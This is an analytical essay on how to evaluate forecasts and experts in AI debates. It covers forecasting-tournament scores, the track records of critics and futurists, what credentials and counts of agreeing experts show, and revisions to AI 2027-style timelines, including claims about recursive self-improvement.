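The rule for grading forecasts matters as much as the choice of forecasts. The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The ledger's test was the number of American radiologists, which grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that the advice was bad, but not whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which was the forecast.

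Todd's rule is also ambiguous for longer forecasts. It could mean adding up to a year, or multiplying the wait by up to three. In January 2025 Amodei said "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. If the deadline is taken as the end of 2027, adding a year moves it to the end of 2028, while tripling the wait moves it to autumn 2033.

AI 2027 gives a rough way to choose between these, because its writers checked how fast events were following their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of what they had predicted, and in July they revised this to about 75%. At those speeds, something predicted to take two years would take 32 to 37 months. Extending Amodei's timeline in the same proportion would move his deadline to between late 2028 and mid-2029.

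That estimate rests on one scenario, whose writers do not run a lab, and on less than two years of data. Older forecasts slipped much further. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Correcting for lag also assumes that the predicted event eventually happens, so it does not help with a forecast that may be wrong in direction.

### The 2022 tournament

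A larger comparison began before ChatGPT's release, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The organisers fixed the questions in advance and everyone gave probabilities, so nobody could choose afterwards which forecasts to count.

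The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows of the table are benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The Brier scores treat each as a yes-or-no question.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
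| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

The experts were less wrong on all four questions, but the same improvement in language models decided them all, so they are close to being a single question. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. Multiplying the four ratios together, as if the questions were independent, would give about 65.

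The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. One reason is that the experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. The experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. People who expect fast progress in every field will seem accurate in whichever one happens to speed up.

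The tournament also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, though both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have been badly wrong.

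An observer can compare both lab leaders' and critics' forecasts with the trend. Anyone who does no better than a straight line extended from last year's data has shown no special insight, however often they turn out to be right. Forecasters had also made similar mistakes before this tournament. An earlier study published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that forecasters in another tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

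### The Millennium problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts of when AI would solve one of them show how badly people can misjudge a change in trend, and how much the wording of a question matters.

In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, so the 10% forecast scores 0.81. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it together by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous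 Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

One event happening after a 10% forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. But superforecasters had also given 2.3% to the Olympiad gold and between 7% and 20% to the benchmark scores, and all of these forecasts erred on the low side. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, over the nine months to spring 2026, both groups on the LEAP panel had already raised their expectations of AI's impact. An observer who adjusts the panel's new forecasts for the old bias may therefore correct the same mistake twice.

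Some forecasts that sound wrong have not failed. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but that question requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge took part in it, and the Navier–Stokes solution would count only after a journal publishes it. Some forecasters did well on a question without those conditions, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, where 182 people gave a 58% chance that somebody, human or machine, would solve one. If the organisers resolve it as a yes, that forecast scores 0.18.

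### Two critics' records

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely cited AI sceptics. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu found that he was wrong on almost every prediction that had come due. In a talk in November 2024, for instance, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

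Zitron gives no probabilities, so Luu estimated them from the language and put several statements at 99.9999% or higher. Someone who meant that would be wrong about once in a million such statements. One miss at that level scores almost exactly 1. The estimate is harsh, because people exaggerate when angry, but a writer who wants readers to allow for exaggeration can't also expect them to treat every statement as a finding.

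Luu was more careful than many of Zitron's opponents. Zitron's supposed claim that OpenAI would collapse within two years was listed on Reddit as a failed prediction. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction had not failed. Luu still left it out, because a company that is losing money must do one or the other. Scorers should drop such statements even when they count in the speaker's favour.

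Luu doesn't work at a lab and owns shares in AI companies mainly through index funds, but the review is one person's work and its tone is contemptuous. Luu used ChatGPT to draw up the first list of predictions, then checked it against Zitron's posts. Luu admits that reading many bad arguments in a row makes a grader sloppy, and corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that Zitron probably meant a different model. Scoring by several people working independently would be better. Still, the record is so one-sided that few errors of that size would change the overall result.

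Gary Marcus's record is much better, and harder to assess. At the end of 2025 he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year as correct. If high confidence meant 90%, he should have expected about 15 correct, so the count is consistent with his stated confidence. But he scored the predictions himself, and his account of the year mixes plain facts, such as that AGI had not arrived, with judgements, such as that agents had not proved reliable.

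Some of his predictions were also safe. He forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. He expected home robots to be "all demo and very little product" and the backlash against AI to grow. He also predicted that his list for 2026 would do less well than the last one, which was likely because the last one had scored 16 out of 17.

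A much larger test had a similar result. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletters and judge them on the evidence up to 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims the models could check, and was most accurate when he described a specific technical fault.

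A set of 2,218 claims largely removes the problem of small samples but brings others. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, readers pointed out that no person had checked the verdicts. The dataset's creator conceded that having language models grade claims about language models was circular, and could only invite people to check examples themselves. Another reader complained that Marcus ties obvious claims, such as that chatbots make mistakes, to sweeping forecasts of collapse. Because the models scored each claim separately, a hundred correct remarks about errors could outweigh one wrong forecast that mattered more. Many of the claims described the present and were not forecasts.

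The closing date helps Marcus too, since it falls before the year's results in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict that progress. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. So an observer has good reason to listen when Marcus says a particular product is unreliable, but much less when he predicts what AI will not be able to do next year, a difference that an average over both kinds of claim would hide.

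### Marking one's own forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and longtime futurist, is often credited with 86% accuracy. Luu went through the same predictions and counted 7% as correct. That gap is too wide to come from disagreement over a few borderline cases. Luu notes that futurists often count a prediction as correct when only part of it came true, or when it came true many years late. The 7% is one strict grader's figure and may be too low, but the 86% should carry no weight until someone without a stake in it gets a similar result.

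Self-grading need not be generous, however. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its success rate is 48% if partly right predictions get no credit, 57% if they get half credit, and 67% if a lenient grader gives them full credit.

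The grader's discretion matters more in some years than in others. The predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate for that year is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted. The report's editors tell readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion", and they publish the original wording and the reason for each verdict so that anyone can regrade the predictions.

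A success rate of about half also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The editors try to predict specific events, such as a particular deal falling through or a benchmark reaching a certain level, most of which would be unlikely in any given year. They could easily have reached 90% by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. They did much better on what AI companies would do (75%, with half credit) than on investment or geopolitics (38% for each), and they say that most of their misses got the timing wrong, not the direction. Because they attach no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether they knew which of their predictions were unlikely to come true.

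Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their AI 2027 predictions strictly, in a way outsiders can check. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, events seemed to be moving at 75% to 84% of the predicted pace. They considered this method worse and led with the lower figure of 65%. They also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs and compared progress with both the published curve and the one their model should have produced. Either comparison alone would have been accurate but misleading, because AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was growing at 66% of the speed predicted by the published curve but was slightly ahead of the corrected one.

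These cases differ from Kurzweil's mainly in whether an outsider could repeat the grading. Grading by an outsider who withholds the list of predictions is no better than grading by a forecaster who publishes it.

### From short forecasts to long ones

Even a complete and honest record may not identify the person to trust. In *Track Records*, Huang tested this with a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each repeatedly tosses the coin and predicts the next result, and all can see each other's past accuracy. In one version, the scientists rank each other but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also shift their opinions towards those of colleagues with the best records. The second community ended up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few people. Something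 similar could happen if AI forecasters all move towards the views of whoever did best last year.

Huang also mentions a simpler problem, that the best forecasters may choose the hardest questions and so have worse records. In public argument, people often do the reverse and choose easy questions. For example, a critic can build a long list of successes by predicting every month that AGI will not arrive within the next month.

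The claims that matter most are usually about events decades away, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to judge them by a forecaster's short-run score. Its organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, from AI and from other causes. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. A good record on benchmarks or a correct prediction that a product would disappoint is therefore not evidence that a lab leader or critic has good judgement about catastrophe.

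More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the result will hardly distinguish between them.

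## What credentials and numbers of experts show

Most people who comment on AI have no record of scored forecasts, so readers tend to judge them by their titles and prizes, and by how many other experts agree with them. Goldman argues that both kinds of evidence come down to agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners judge that the student has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or at least believes, what they take to be the basic facts. A credential therefore shows that earlier experts agreed with its holder about the basics, and it is no more reliable than their judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt even though their profession valued credentials highly.

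Outsiders can rely on credentials most when they can check the work of the people who first granted them. If a doctor's treatments visibly work and she trains others, her students probably know something too. The same reasoning supports trusting people who build AI models, since anyone can see that the models run. It gives little reason to trust anyone's authority on what AI will do in 2030, because no university tests people on that. The title of superforecaster is a partial exception, since people earn it through the accuracy of their past forecasts.

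### Matching the credential to the claim

The credentials that come up in arguments about AI help with quite different claims.

| Background | What others have approved | Claims it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models | Systems that work, or papers that reviewers accepted | How a model works, and whether a process claim is plausible | Effects on jobs, dates of future advances |
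| Mathematics | Proofs | Whether a result is correct, new and important | How soon AI will produce the next one |
| Cognitive science | Research on how people think | Whether a test measures the ability it is named after | Whether a machine could do the task in another way |
| Economics | Research on wages, output and trade | What AI is doing to employment and growth | What models will be able to do |
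| Forecasting | Accurate probabilities on past questions | Events in the next few years | Technical causes, events decades away |
| Journalism | Reporting that editors trusted | What happened inside a company | Whether a technical claim is right |

Gary Marcus's training in cognitive science is a reason to listen when he says that a model can answer fluently without understanding, but not to trust him on Anthropic's future revenue. Reporters can also be experts in what Goldman calls the weak sense, meaning that they know the evidence and what leading researchers think of it, even if they are wrong about the main question.

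Closely relevant credentials don't guarantee accurate predictions. Economists and machine-learning researchers had the most relevant training to predict the result of METR's early 2025 experiment with programmers, and both groups got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### Atiyah's proof

On 24 September 2018 Michael Atiyah, then 89, told an audience in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had won the Fields Medal in 1966 and the Abel Prize in 2004, two of the highest honours in mathematics. His five-page written argument depended on what he called the Todd function, described in another unpublished paper. Specialists could not make sense of the function's supposed properties. The mathematical physicist John Baez told the journal Science that the proof piled up impressive claims with no argument to connect them.

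Atiyah's medals were a good reason for specialists to read the five pages, which few would have done for an unknown author. But the proof was missing steps, and the medals didn't make up for them. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann points out in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that awards mainly reflect past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Atiyah's recent record was also a warning, because he had announced short proofs of two other difficult results in 2016 and 2017, and other mathematicians had accepted neither.

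Levent Alpöge had no Fields Medal when he announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although two Fields Medallists had supervised his theses, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Observers could believe him within a day because the proof had passed the Lean checks. Hours after the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil drew attention to a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted without AI, which ran to more than 900 pages. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft, and Masullo says it is far from ready, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Vakil's standing is a good reason for specialists to spend weeks on Masullo's draft, but not for anyone else to treat it as a proof.

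### Tao and 2050

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, knows the mathematics around the Riemann hypothesis extremely well and uses AI in his own research. In October 2026 he commented on when the hypothesis might be proved, but reports of his comment differ. Understanding AI writes that he speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The New Indian Express reports him as saying that nobody could expect a solution before then. thezvi reproduces a list of failed predictions that quotes Tao, with words omitted, as saying that the problem needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". The list dates this to 35 days before the proof, which would be 16 October.

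The word "maybe" makes the remark a guess with no probability attached, so nobody can give it a Brier score. The newspaper's version is much firmer than the quoted words. Even as a guess, the remark was off by 24 years. A week before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus, most of whom presumably know far less number theory than Tao, still expected it in about 2035 and were off by nine years.

Other mathematicians were just as surprised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis settled in his lifetime. OpenAI's model proved that weaker statement in October. Daniel Litt, who had checked the unit distance proof, bet in December 2024 that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost. He had accepted even odds, which shows only that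 he thought a proof less likely than not, a reasonable view at the time.

Tao has also made good forecasts. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports his 2025 prediction that within a few years AI would work through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. OpenAI's release of October 2026, drawn from about 4,000 problems, was a large step in that direction. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes a 2014 panel at which Tao predicted that computers would check mathematicians' papers, and other panellists found the idea preposterous. All five panellists had won the same prize, so an observer could not have used it to tell which of them was right.

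Tao may have been right about what the Riemann hypothesis required. In a March 2026 interview published by Patel (*Terence Tao*), he said that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says that he set out to combine two quite different ideas. Tao misjudged how soon AI could help someone find a proof. Mathematicians learn over a career how hard a problem is for people using known methods, but the date of a proof also depended on how fast AI was improving, which staff at the labs knew more about than Tao did.

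After the proof, Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." This statement deserves much more weight than the date he gave, because it is a judgement about mathematics. But it is an early judgement, since mathematicians have had only two weeks to study 17 million lines of code.

### Prizewinners who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They disagree about how far current methods will go and how dangerous the result would be.

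In December 2024 Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shares his alarm and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI with no goals of its own. LeCun, a professor at New York University, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He thinks language models are a dead end for reaching human-level AI and has dismissed fears of extinction. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, also called language models a dead end in a 2025 interview, because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from experience. But he expects AI to succeed humanity eventually and has argued that people shouldn't fear it.

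All four have a Turing Award, so the award has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't settle this. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that doesn't settle it either, because both prize committees honoured methods that had proved useful over decades and did not examine anyone's views on extinction.

Other long disputes also have people with good credentials on both sides. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who sided with people spreading doubt about climate change. Such disputes would probably end sooner if one side had no one with good credentials.

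Splitting the four men's positions into smaller claims is more useful. The 2026 results in mathematics count against strong versions of the view that language models are a dead end. But labs also train these models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to what Sutton recommends, so he could claim some of the credit. There is no comparable evidence yet on the chance of extinction within thirty years, so someone who defers to Hinton on it is relying on his general judgement.

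### What a second expert adds

If prizes cannot decide the matter, counting the experts on each side may seem the obvious next step. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this works. Suppose an expert endorses 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so that one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. A second expert then endorses the same claim. The combined ratio is

ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

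Both chances in the brackets assume that the first expert has already endorsed the claim. If the second expert examines it independently and is equally reliable, the bracket is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, and the combined ratio is 9. If the second expert always repeats the first, they will agree whether or not the claim is true, so the bracket is 1 and the ratio stays at 3. Adding more people who repeat the same opinion doesn't change the ratio.

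In an intermediate case, someone copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently. They will agree with 80% of the true claims the first expert has endorsed and 60% of the false ones. The bracket is then about 1.3 and the combined ratio is 4. The table shows the effect on an observer who starts with 20% credence.

| Who endorses the claim | Combined ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
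| One expert | 3 | 43% |
| Two independent experts | 9 | 69% |
| One expert, and one who copies half the time | 4 | 50% |
| One expert, and any number who always copy | 3 | 43% |

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if they are just as likely to repeat the first expert's claim when it is false as when it is true, even if they repeat only 40% of the first expert's claims. For their agreement to count, they must be able to notice errors that the first expert missed. Goldman says they can do this by using a separate source, such as a new experiment, or by hearing the first expert's reasons and looking hard for flaws in them.

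A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Three experts who each examined a claim independently have a combined ratio of 27, while a hundred people who repeat one expert have a combined ratio of only 3. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often been influenced by the same third person.

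### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but gives a qualified defence of doing so. He rejects Goldman's principle that people who merely follow an expert never add any evidence, arguing that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

The principle can fail when an observer doesn't know how good the first expert is. Suppose half of all experts are good and endorse 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while the other half are poor and endorse 40% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The averages are still 60% and 20%, so one endorsement is still three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. A second person never examines claims but is good at choosing whom to follow, and repeats 80% of good experts' endorsements and 20% of poor experts'. Both people then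 endorse 36% of true claims and 7% of false ones, a ratio of about 5. The ratio rises because the second person's agreement is evidence that the first expert is reliable.

When a careful mathematician accepts a colleague's word on a proof without reading it, that is some evidence that the proof is right. But each additional person who agrees adds less evidence. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Once the first few agree, it can be sensible for everyone after them to copy, even those whose own evidence points the other way. A thousand people may then agree because of what two or three of them knew. Reactions to an AI announcement on social media can easily form this way.

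### Employees of one lab, and critics who cite one another

Suppose 200 employees of a lab say its new model is transformative. They have probably seen the same demonstrations and heard the same briefings, and many own shares. Colleagues who disagree may keep quiet or leave. An observer should treat the 200 statements as a few pieces of evidence at most, unless the employees describe different things they tried themselves.

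People with separate experience can still make the same mistake. The programmers in METR's experiment worked on their own tasks, yet they tended to misjudge AI's effect on their speed in the same direction. People prone to the same mistake will often agree on a false claim, so their agreement is weak evidence even if they have never spoken. Agreement between staff at rival labs is better evidence than agreement within one lab, but staff at rival labs still share the industry's interest in optimism.

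Critics' claims need the same discount. LeCun's dismissal of Claude Mythos Preview was a reply to the security company AISLE's account of its own test, so an article that quotes both LeCun and AISLE is still based on one test. Semgrep ran a separate test, which added new evidence. If a newsletter cites a newspaper story whose main source was the newsletter's author, the two count as one source. It is safer to count separate tests and documents than the people who mention them.

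### Experts outside their field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts judge questions in a field where they lack expertise. Levy limits the term to cases where they rely on their own assessment rather than on that field's experts. Ballantyne allows that some trespassers can defend themselves by showing that their skills carry over to the other field.

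Experts who make forecasts about AI find it hard to avoid judging questions outside their own field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an expert on neural networks but not on hospitals, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Economists also go beyond their expertise when they say what models will be able to do in five years, as do lab leaders when they predict unemployment. A forecast such as "AI will replace most office workers by 2030" requires knowledge of both computer science and economics, so no one is fully qualified to make it.

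Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. To count experts properly, a novice has to know whether the experts depend on each other too much. But scientists rightly depend on each other, and only a specialist can tell how much is too much. To compare biases, the novice has to weigh the pressures on each side. Even recognizing an expert who has strayed outside their field takes expertise. William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change, looks like one, but climate science relies on physics. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices who judge between experts must be at least as unreliable.

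Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have in certain universities, newspapers or journals to new people and claims, not to decide from scratch whom to trust. Someone who starts by trusting bad sources can apply the same criteria carefully and still trust the wrong people. Levy would rather improve the signals that people rely on, much as trade associations and stock exchanges helped buyers who no longer knew the sellers personally.

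His argument is convincing for disputes like the one between the Turing Award winners. A reader who decides that LeCun's company biases him more than Bengio's non-profit biases Bengio probably does so because they already sympathised with Bengio. In such cases it is better to stay close to one's original estimate than to side with either expert.

The argument is weaker where outsiders can check a claim. Most people who accepted the Riemann proof trusted others' reports about Lean, as Levy would expect. But he also argues that an established view can survive because overturning it might take several laboratories years of work. That doesn't apply to a Lean file, which one sceptical mathematician can run on a computer. Trusting a report about such a file is safer because many people could easily expose the report if it were false.

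### Critics without credentials

A critic doesn't need credentials to make an objection that others can check. When the company Harmonic said in 2025 that its AI had proved a conjecture known as Erdős problem 124, Thomas Bloom replied that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data, according to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025). Bloom is an expert, but an anonymous reader who found the solution in an old paper and posted the page number would have deserved the same attention.

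An observer can check an objection directly if it points to a particular number, passage or step and it is clear what would show it to be wrong. An example is "Question 14 of the benchmark appeared on this website in 2023." An observer can weigh an objection like "Anyone who understands intelligence can see that this is a trick" only by the speaker's expertise and record.

Nobody can check everything, so the time a check takes matters too. If an objection takes ten minutes to check and only one in twenty is right, finding a real error takes a little over three hours on average. That is little time to spend if a law or a large investment depends on the claim. A 900-page manuscript from an unknown author takes far longer to check, but the author can cut that time to almost nothing by supplying a Lean proof of a trusted statement.

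In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Hardy verified some of them, which persuaded him to take the others seriously.

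## Assessing a forecast when there is nothing yet to show

Nobody can check a prediction about 2030 the way Hardy checked Ramanujan's formulas, so an observer has to examine the case for it. Some forecasters extend a measured trend. They may also explain what will cause the event, name milestones that should come first, and stake money or reputation on being right.

Many recent statements from the labs offer little of this. In late November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He said the next year would matter greatly but gave no date for the arrival, so nobody will be able to show that the statement was wrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled a more exact forecast from October, when an Anthropic employee predicted that AI would beat people at AI research within nine months,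 or by about July 2027. When Patel asked why, the employee mentioned inside information he could not discuss, as Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) recounts. Observers can check that forecast next summer, but they can't examine the reasons for it now.

### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes its trends and revisions. One milestone it tracks is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had concluded that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5.

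Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder, from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and if task length doubles every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months. Even a well-measured trend can't give a date unless the threshold is known. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) calls it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

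The group's largest revision came in November, after METR had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

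Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. The model is probably wrong somewhere, as its makers acknowledge, since it gave so little probability to what then seems to have happened. They nevertheless used it for one of their new estimates, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic, including staff's reports of their own speed. At the bottom of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

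Naam disputes the trend itself. He calculates from the companies' own records that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would reach the benchmark figure in about 20 months. Whether the gap is growing therefore matters more than its size, and Naam finds that it is growing.

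### Explaining the cause

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI is a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers, and will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

His argument has three main steps. First, he says AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, as mathematics shows. Second, AI research consists largely of such problems, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and can find out by trying it. Third, once AI does this research, several years of progress will happen in one year. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have a 51% chance.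 An observer who finds every step convincing should therefore be much less sure of the whole argument, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

The second step has drawn the most interesting objections. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes up a point from Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the work lies in choosing a measure that a model can't game and in finding the data to improve it. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cites a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter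 text and generate it artificially. This is a good answer to the worry that AI would need experts from every field to supply its data, but it doesn't show that AI can choose what to measure next.

Some direct evidence on that counts against Patel. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Patel could answer that his forecast concerns future models, and that AI solved a Millennium problem without any proven talent for asking deep questions. The experiment is still the better guide to present ability. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, and if Patel is right, the gap should show signs of closing.

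Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the third step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he discusses the "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding ways to get more progress out of a fixed stock of computers and data. Each gain would speed up the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence can't support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo, who was debating him and doesn't work for a lab, puts it above 50%, so the lab employee is the more cautious forecaster in this case.

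Kapoor and his colleagues focus mostly on what happens after AI improves. They expect rapid improvement, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials could still take years. They also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. An observer could test this view by recording how long each stage takes in one industry, which would be more informative than another benchmark.

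### The LEAP panel

Forecasters on the LEAP panel gave numbers for many separate questions, which makes it easier to see where their expectations fail. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

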